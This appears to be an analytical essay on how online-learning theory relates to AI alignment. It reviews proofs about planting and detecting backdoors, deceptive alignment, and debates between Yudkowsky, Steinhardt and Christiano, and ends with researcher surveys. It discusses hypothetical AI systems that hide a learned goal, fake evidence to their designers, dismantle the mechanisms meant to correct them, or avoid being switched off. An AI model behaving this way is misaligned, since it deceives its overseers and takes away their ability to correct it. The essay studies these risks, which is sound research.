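$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means a quantity proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to constant factors. Reliable detection is therefore possible exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

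The defender relearns the function. It labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the function it received, uses a learning algorithm to predict the output on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh inputs. If most predictions disagree with the actual output, it reports a backdoor. The random inputs usually miss the places where $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the predictions follow $f$. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, enough repetitions bring the chance of a wrong verdict to about 0.015 percent. If $d$ were a billion, the same proof would guarantee a chance below 1 percent only for backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 1.5 trillion.

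This method can take exponential time. Any class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defense, but Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that logical circuits of reasonable size have none. This class includes essentially every function a computer can evaluate quickly. Their attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random, flips the output on the trigger, and scrambles the code so that nobody can efficiently find the change. For 100-bit inputs and circuits that take a million bits to describe, a defender with unlimited time would be wrong with probability about $10^{-23}$. As the inputs get longer, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss.

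Sometimes the defender can use the function's structure instead. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth $k$ covers a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. If two trees disagree on the trigger but on at most a fraction $2^{-60}$ of all inputs, the trigger must reach a leaf at depth 30 or more in at least one of the trees. The defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf that deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input does so with probability at most one in a million.

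Christiano and colleagues would like similar defenses for neural networks but have few examples. They give a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, but whose gates each receive every pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a check for unusual activity at individual gates would miss the backdoor.

The paper studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, with $\mathcal D$ as the training distribution and $f$ as a cooperative model. The analogy fails at step 2 because the attacker's trigger is chosen at random, while a deceptive model's trigger need not be. A model that misbehaves only after its release date may have a trigger that never occurs in training, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Relearning the function also may not remove the deception if ordinary learning produced it. However, designers can examine the whole training process, whereas the defender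 sees only its result. In the circuit example, knowing the attacker's secret key would make the trigger easy to find.

### Does hardness make alignment unpredictable?

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that computational hardness can also protect a language model. They treat each safe response as a function that marks which tokens, or word fragments, belong to it. The model decides token by token what belongs in the safe response to a request. The lowest limit on mistakes any learner can guarantee is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses.

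In 2017, Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within some constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that neither users nor attackers can predict how many mistakes a model will make, so attackers can't break its alignment in a predictable way.

The hardness result rules out only a fast algorithm that works for every class, and the dimension of a particular class may be easy to estimate. The halving algorithm gives a simple upper limit of 19 mistakes for a million safe responses. Even the exact dimension wouldn't predict what a given model will do, because it describes the best possible learner on the worst sequence, and that learner finds out after each token whether it was right. A deployed model gets no such feedback. Developers can estimate its failure rate on ordinary requests by sampling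 its answers, without computing any dimension.

Spelda and Stritecky's test used a handful of prompts. The "safe" answer was a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper, and they used its length, 13 tokens, as the mistake bound. But a class with a Littlestone dimension of 13 contains at least 8,192 functions, while a class with one function has a dimension of 0. The four models they tried gave the expected sentence when the prompt included the whole paper, which shows little more than that the models can quote a document.

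In another prompt, a false hint that reversed the sentence was enough to produce a wrong answer. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attackers who know the safe response can do this, and hope that developers can keep such responses private. But the safe response to many harmful requests is a refusal, which attackers already know.

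## Did this make alignment's worst case seem foreign to machine learning researchers?

Most of the last section's theorems about learned functions date from 2024 or later. By then, writers on alignment had worried about such functions for more than a decade, and many machine learning researchers had paid little attention. One possible reason is that the two groups put the adversary in different places. Someone who learned about worst cases from regret bounds expects the algorithm to be known and the data to be adversarial, so a worst case over what the algorithm has learned might look like an error in the setup.

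If this hypothesis is right, the reasons researchers gave for resisting alignment should reflect it. A learning theorist might have complained, for example, that alignment writers let the adversary pick the learner and that no guarantee can hold under that assumption. Complaints that dangerous systems are a century away, or that the subject is speculation, wouldn't count as support, because people unfamiliar with regret bounds can make them too. Learning theorists should also have resisted alignment more than other machine learning researchers did.

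### An argument about coin tosses

In the earliest relevant exchange, it was a writer on alignment who objected to the learning theorists' adversary. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote about Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm. Picking an expert at random lowers the multiplier on the best expert's mistakes in the mistake bound from 2.41 to 1.39, and Yudkowsky found it suspicious that noise should improve a predictor.

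Yudkowsky's explanation was that the randomized learner faces a weaker opponent. Both bounds cover the worst case, in which the environment acts like "an adversarial superintelligence" that can predict everything about the learner except its coin tosses.

The essay also points out that the deterministic bound assumes a very malicious environment, even though it doesn't mention an adversary. Every expert has to be right whenever the learner is right, so that the learner finds out nothing about them, and barely half of the weight may be on the wrong outcome whenever the learner is wrong. A smaller upper bound also doesn't imply fewer mistakes, since two algorithms with proven limits of 1,000 and 100 errors might both make 8 in practice. Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems, as long as some experts are right more than half the time.

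This prediction holds in a simple case where 70 percent of the weight is on the right outcome in each of 1,000 rounds. Weighted majority makes no mistakes, while the randomized version makes about 300. One commenter simulated experts with independent errors and also found that randomizing made the average result worse.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments and accepted Yudkowsky's description. Aaronson called the field "mathematicized paranoia", but explained that theorists don't literally believe in a hostile environment. They assume one to avoid presuming that they know which inputs will arrive. The two agreed on the mathematical result that if the designer knows the probability distribution of the inputs, some deterministic algorithm does at least as well on average as any randomized one.

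Aaronson gave an example where randomness helps if the distribution is unknown. In a string of a million bits, a quarter are ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which half. Any deterministic method may have to read 250,001 bits, because the first 250,000 it reads could all be zeros. A method that reads bits at random finds a one after four tries on average, whatever the string looks like.

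Yudkowsky answered that designers should work out what they believe about the inputs and optimize for that. Aaronson thought this was a lot to expect, since programmers usually have only a vague idea of the typical input and still want their programs to work.

Ordinary data can also be an algorithm's worst case, even when no opponent chose it. A simple version of the sorting method quicksort always splits a list at its first element, which makes it slowest on lists that are already in order, and such lists are common. It makes about 50 million comparisons on an ordered list of 10,000 items, but would average only about 156,000 if it split at a random element. Another commenter said that an algorithm without randomness can run into its worst case by accident, while one with randomness would need a malicious superintelligence to reach it.

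Yudkowsky thus found a worst case over environments unrealistic, because most environments aren't trying to make the learner fail. This is consistent with the later example of the smile maximizer, because that AI system is intelligent and has a reason to deceive people. But a learning theorist could raise the same objection to alignment's worst case and ask why anyone should treat a trained network as an opponent.

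### Two versions of a late betrayal

Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014) uses regret bounds to answer the common criticism that non-Bayesian statistics works only if its model is correct or the data are independent draws from one distribution. It also describes a learner that competes with every computer program. The learner penalizes more complicated programs more heavily and nearly matches any given program once it has enough data.

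Yudkowsky replied with the example of the smile maximizer, which he said would fake its evidence so that its designers wouldn't notice how badly they had generalized. He called this the "Context Change Problem" and doubted that Steinhardt's kind of algorithm could handle it.

Steinhardt thought the problem was "a very bad testing ground" for a technique, because nobody could say without a lot of hand-waving whether any method would solve it. Steinhardt also doubted that the problem would occur, reasoning that any agent that functioned at close to a human level would be robust to changes of context. Another reader objected that humans make mistakes all the time when the context changes.

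One of Steinhardt's reasons was about vagueness and the other was a prediction about intelligent systems. Neither was that the adversary was in the wrong place, but the same reply contains something closer to the hypothesis. Steinhardt wrote that without any assumptions we are "completely screwed", since moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode. Assuming that a computer program of less than $10^{15}$ bits turns the learner's actions into utility doesn't help much, because for each such program there is another, only slightly longer, that behaves identically up to the present and then severely penalizes the learner's next decision.

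This program and the smile maximizer both behave well until the stakes are high, and then behave badly. But Yudkowsky placed the adversary inside the AI system, while Steinhardt placed it in the environment that the system acts on. Steinhardt's choice is what one would expect from somebody used to regret bounds, and it changes the problem. Designers who worry about an adversarial environment want a learner that is cautious about its next action, but they can't rely on that caution if the adversary is the learner itself.

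Steinhardt's proposed solution has the same limitation. It gives the learner an extra action called "query programmer", with a small fixed loss, such as 0.001. If a wrong action has a loss of 1, asking has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.1 percent, so the learner would ask a lot at first and gradually act more on its own. Yudkowsky had sketched a similar Bayesian system that is uncertain about its utility function and asks its programmers about the ambiguities. The work on mentors later turned this idea into theorems. But a query only helps if the system's goal is to do what the programmers would say. A system whose goal is already to produce smiles, and which can predict that its programmers would object to its plan, has no reason to ask.

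The two sides also had different standards of proof. Yudkowsky wanted an account of how to reason that would give right answers with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge. Steinhardt wanted methods that run on real computers and come with guarantees. He considered the Bayesian assumption that the data come from the prior too unrealistic to be useful.

### Can a loss tell what else a system is doing?

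By 2018, the main argument was between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano knew online learning well and had built an alignment proposal partly on it. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky describes the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose we train an AI system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. We can easily run a program on many scrambled cubes and count how often it succeeds and how many moves it needs. But the program might also use the computer's memory chips as a radio transmitter to send signals to mobile phones, and its loss would be the same with or without the transmitter. A designer can write a loss for solving the cube but can't write one that also requires the program to do nothing else.

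No regret bound helps here, because the transmitter doesn't affect the loss. Christiano agreed that there was a problem and explained that it arises because training optimizes the system only for solving cubes but can produce a system that itself optimizes for something else. Christiano hoped that a smarter overseer with insight into the system's reasoning would first look for harmful side effects in the system's output, then search for situations in which the system might behave badly. Christiano considered both steps hard but saw no strong reason for pessimism.

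Yudkowsky also relied on an idea familiar from learning theory, a loss that comes from outside the learner. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, improved by training its network to imitate the results of its own longer searches. Yudkowsky wasn't worried that this would change its goal, because the rules of Go always determine who has won. But a network has no outside measure of success if it trains only on the answers it produces with more computation. If the extra computation doesn't reliably improve those answers, nothing in the process will correct them. Christiano accepted that the method could be no better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected humans to reach good enough answers eventually.

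In another exchange that year, the two disagreed about strange inputs. Yudkowsky expected networks to have "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical but make the network do something unintended. Researchers already knew of adversarial examples, images that look normal to people but are misclassified by a network. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful system would keep running into such inputs, because a plan that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random plan. A designer therefore couldn't assume that training a system on a loss would make it minimize that loss.

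Christiano answered in terms of online learning that the designers would train the system on exactly the strange inputs it generated, and keep doing so as those inputs changed. He already expected neural networks to behave as if they had a regret bound. He also guessed that adversarial examples would largely disappear with enough training on them and a large enough network, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

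But Christiano didn't think this settled the matter. The harder case was one where even a few errors are too many, because the model fails by deciding it is time to dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it. This was the worst case that alignment writers feared, and Christiano, who knew regret bounds thoroughly, said plainly that low regret wouldn't be enough. Christiano hoped to train for a wide safety margin around such behavior.

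Another participant questioned whether adding up scores for single decisions could ever measure what people want. One wrong character may ruin a whole computer program. If a system gets each of 1,000 characters right with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent, its average score is 99.9 percent, but its chance of writing a working program is about 37 percent. Christiano replied that the people supervising the system could take this into account when they score each decision.

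Christiano's rough estimate was a better than one-in-three chance that alignment methods, once they worked, would keep working with little new effort as AI improved, much as encryption software does when users choose longer keys. He thought Yudkowsky was over 90 percent confident that this wouldn't happen.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already discussed whether experiments could settle such disagreements. Christiano had suggested in 2016 that they should at least be able to agree that the question was empirical. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that the evidence would come too late, and that experiments on simple systems wouldn't test the step that mattered most. If a simple system learned a concept perfectly, that might only be because the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. If it failed, Christiano could say that a more capable system would do better.

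Some readers of Christiano's proposals had trouble with the learning theory. One, who had started studying online learning to evaluate them, asked in 2018 which parts of the scheme corresponded to the comparison class and to the true answer a learner sees after each round. Christiano replied that bandit learners don't need the true answer, and that saying a model "can learn" to do something roughly means that it competes with a class containing a strategy that does it. The reader then asked whether a regret bound would still require knowing the size of that class, as Hedge's does.

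### Researchers who worked in both fields

Christiano's career is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the hypothesis. In 2014, Christiano published an open problem in online learning at the Conference on Learning Theory, one of the field's main venues. According to the introduction to an interview by Filan (2021), Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, worked on alignment at OpenAI, eventually leading the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. The 2015 essay on online guarantees shows that regret bounds gave Christiano a way into alignment.

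Steinhardt also moved into AI safety. In 2016, Steinhardt and Christiano were among the six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which introduced many machine learning researchers to the topic. It covers five problems:

- harmful side effects
- rewards that a system can obtain by cheating
- goals that are too expensive to check often
- unsafe exploration
- inputs that differ from the training data

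None of these is about a trained system that hides an objective of its own. For example, a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody penalized it for that is following its reward.

The paper therefore presented safety to machine learning researchers mostly without an adversary inside the learner. Its authors may have expected the idea to sound foreign, or they may simply have preferred problems that researchers could already study in experiments. *Risks from Learned Optimization* named the inner alignment problem and described it in detail only three years later, in 2019. Before then, most machine learning researchers had no standard account of this worst case to reject.

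Aaronson, who defended the paranoid view of the environment in 2008, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on the theory of AI safety. Three people can't show how a whole field reacted, especially since those who found alignment too strange wouldn't have switched to it. But they show that researchers can know worst-case analysis thoroughly and still take alignment seriously.

Christiano's picture of how things might go wrong also differs from Yudkowsky's example. In the interview with Filan, he expects that by default the world will "gradually drift off the rails" as people understand less and less of what AI systems are doing. He compares this to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates but can never find out why nothing gets done. Violent conflict is also possible if people try to resist. The gradual version consists of many small losses that nobody measures properly, which online learning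 can describe more easily than one sudden betrayal.

### An objection from a learning theorist

The clearest published objection from an online learning theorist came from Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who helped develop the theory of online learning for infinite classes. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) discuss why the alignment problem "has not taken root in the minds of practitioners". One reason they give is that alignment writing confuses two ways a system can cause a catastrophe.

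In what they call strategic misalignment, a system changes the world on purpose because this increases its reward. For example, a recommender might learn to make people's tastes more predictable because predictable people are easier to please. In agnostic misalignment, the system changes the world by accident, as a butterfly's wings might affect the weather. A program that schedules elevators, for instance, affects who meets whom, and one of those meetings might eventually lead to a disaster.

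Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a definition of alignment that covers strategic and non-strategic misalignment alike would count every technology as unsafe, and that a theory without boundaries is "inevitably vacuous". They propose a definition that covers only strategic misalignment and prove that most machine learning algorithms in use at the time don't have this problem. But they warn that careless use of the same technology could lead to it.

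The best evidence for the hypothesis is a leading learning theorist's objection to the form of alignment's worst case. The objection doesn't depend on when powerful systems might arrive, and it resembles the problem with taking the worst case over every function that fits the training data.

However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish deliberate from accidental changes to the world, not the learner from its environment. Their strategic case is a system that does harm on purpose, so they don't reject the idea of a dangerous learner. Their definition refers to the reward that the system optimizes, whereas a system with a different learned objective might change the world to get something else. Their explanation of why practitioners ignored alignment is also the opinion of three authors who were proposing their own definition.

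### What researchers told surveys

Surveys give a broader picture, although none of the main ones asked whether the adversary seemed to be in the wrong place. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth of those invited replied, 352 in all. Some read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable system with a slightly wrong objective may do great harm, because it will push anything the objective leaves out to extreme values.

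Only 11 percent said this wasn't a real problem, and another 19 percent said it wasn't an important one. The other 70 percent thought it at least moderately important, including 5 percent who ranked it among the most important problems in the field. But 63 percent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. In a 2022 follow-up survey with 738 respondents, 69 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49 percent in 2016.

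Most respondents thus accepted that a capable system could be dangerous. But in Russell's argument, the designers write down the wrong objective. The argument doesn't require the system to learn a goal that differs from the loss, so these answers are weak evidence of how researchers would have reacted to the smile maximizer.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Thirty-six percent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe could have many causes, including bad data and careless use, so this question doesn't test the hypothesis either.

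Interviews are more useful because they record reasons. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented them with two arguments. One was that very capable systems won't do exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Opinions on both were divided. Those who disagreed often gave reasons like these:

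- Normal progress in AI would solve the problem.
- People would test systems before using them and fix whatever they found.
- Designers wouldn't choose an objective with such consequences.
- Humans or other AI systems would supervise the system.
- Humans aren't perfectly aligned with each other either.

The reply that designers wouldn't choose such an objective treats a system's goal as whatever the designers write down, much as regret theory takes the loss as given. The reply about testing assumes, as batch learning does, that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. Both fit a weak form of the hypothesis, in which researchers didn't consider that a learned objective could differ from the loss. But anyone who has trained a network by writing a loss and checking the result on test data could pick up the same habits without knowing about regret bounds.

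Critics outside machine learning theory gave other reasons. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects complaints from the dispute between people working on alignment and people working on AI ethics. The ethics side had called worries about alignment fearmongering, a fixation, pseudo-religious and "untethered from reality", or a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. None of these complaints concerns how alignment writers set up their worst case.

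### Other explanations

A simpler explanation for the lack of interest is that few machine learning researchers used regret bounds. By 2016, most of the excitement was about neural networks, for which nobody had such a bound. Researchers may have learned Hedge in a course and never needed it again. If regret theory had made alignment seem foreign, learning theorists should have been more skeptical of it than people who trained networks, but the published survey results don't compare the two groups. The few theorists with a public record on alignment include Christiano, Steinhardt and Aaronson, who all later worked on AI safety, and Shalev-Shwartz, who wanted a narrower definition of the problem.

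Benchmarks probably shaped more people's habits than regret bounds did. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and researchers compare systems by their average score. Suppose a network does something terrible on one input in a million. A benchmark with 10,000 test images has about a 1 percent chance of including such an input, and even then the average score falls by only 0.01 percentage points. A researcher who relies on average scores won't notice a rare failure, whether an opponent picks the input or training happened to produce a bad function. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 88 percent of researchers said their field focused too much on benchmarks.

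Many researchers nevertheless studied worst cases when there was an obvious attacker. Adversarial examples, in which the attacker picks the input as in a regret theorem, became a large research topic in the 2010s. But researchers in machine learning security also studied attackers who tamper with the learned function. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a company that pays a contractor to train a classifier. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest contractor can plant a backdoor that the company can't find by running the classifier on inputs of its choice.

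The adversary's location doesn't seem to have bothered these researchers. But in alignment's worst case, no person put the adversary there. Unlike a dishonest contractor, gradient descent has no motive, so alignment writers had to explain why ordinary training would produce something that acts like an opponent. Until 2019 they mostly did so with thought experiments. This difficulty is close to Yudkowsky's own objection from 2008, that a theorem shouldn't assume an intelligent enemy where none exists.

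Doubts about timing also explain a good deal. In the 2016 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. About a fifth of the researchers Gates interviewed said humanity would never build AI with such general abilities. Somebody who expects dangerous systems in the 2060s can accept Russell's whole argument and still work on something else. This fits the survey's finding that most respondents considered his problem important but thought other work was more valuable at the time.

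Long timelines didn't keep everyone away, though. In 2021, Christiano told Filan that there was a 5 to 10 percent chance within ten years, about 25 percent within 20 and about 50 percent within 40 that AI would greatly speed up most of what people do. Christiano expected AI to make human labor obsolete only about one to five years after that. Christiano's median estimate is fairly close to the average researcher's in 2016, although the two forecasts define their milestones differently. Christiano and other researchers may have disagreed more about whether early work would help, or about how much weight to give a small chance of a very early arrival.

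Learning theorists have since become more interested in alignment. Examples include the work on debate by Chen and colleagues and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), which cites both a paper by Freund and Schapire on playing games with multiplicative weights and *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now has a research agenda on learning theory for alignment. AISI's *Learning Theory* lists several reasons why a model might do well on its training loss and still act unsafely elsewhere, including an external danger, a worst-case prompt from an adversary, and an internal one, a hidden optimizer.

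Regret theory still puts the adversary outside the learner, as it did in 2008, so the adversary's placement can't explain why interest in alignment has grown. Since then, AI systems have become much more capable, and researchers can now test worries about learned objectives on real models. These changes favor the explanations based on timing and missing evidence, although the adversary's placement may still have made the early conversations harder.
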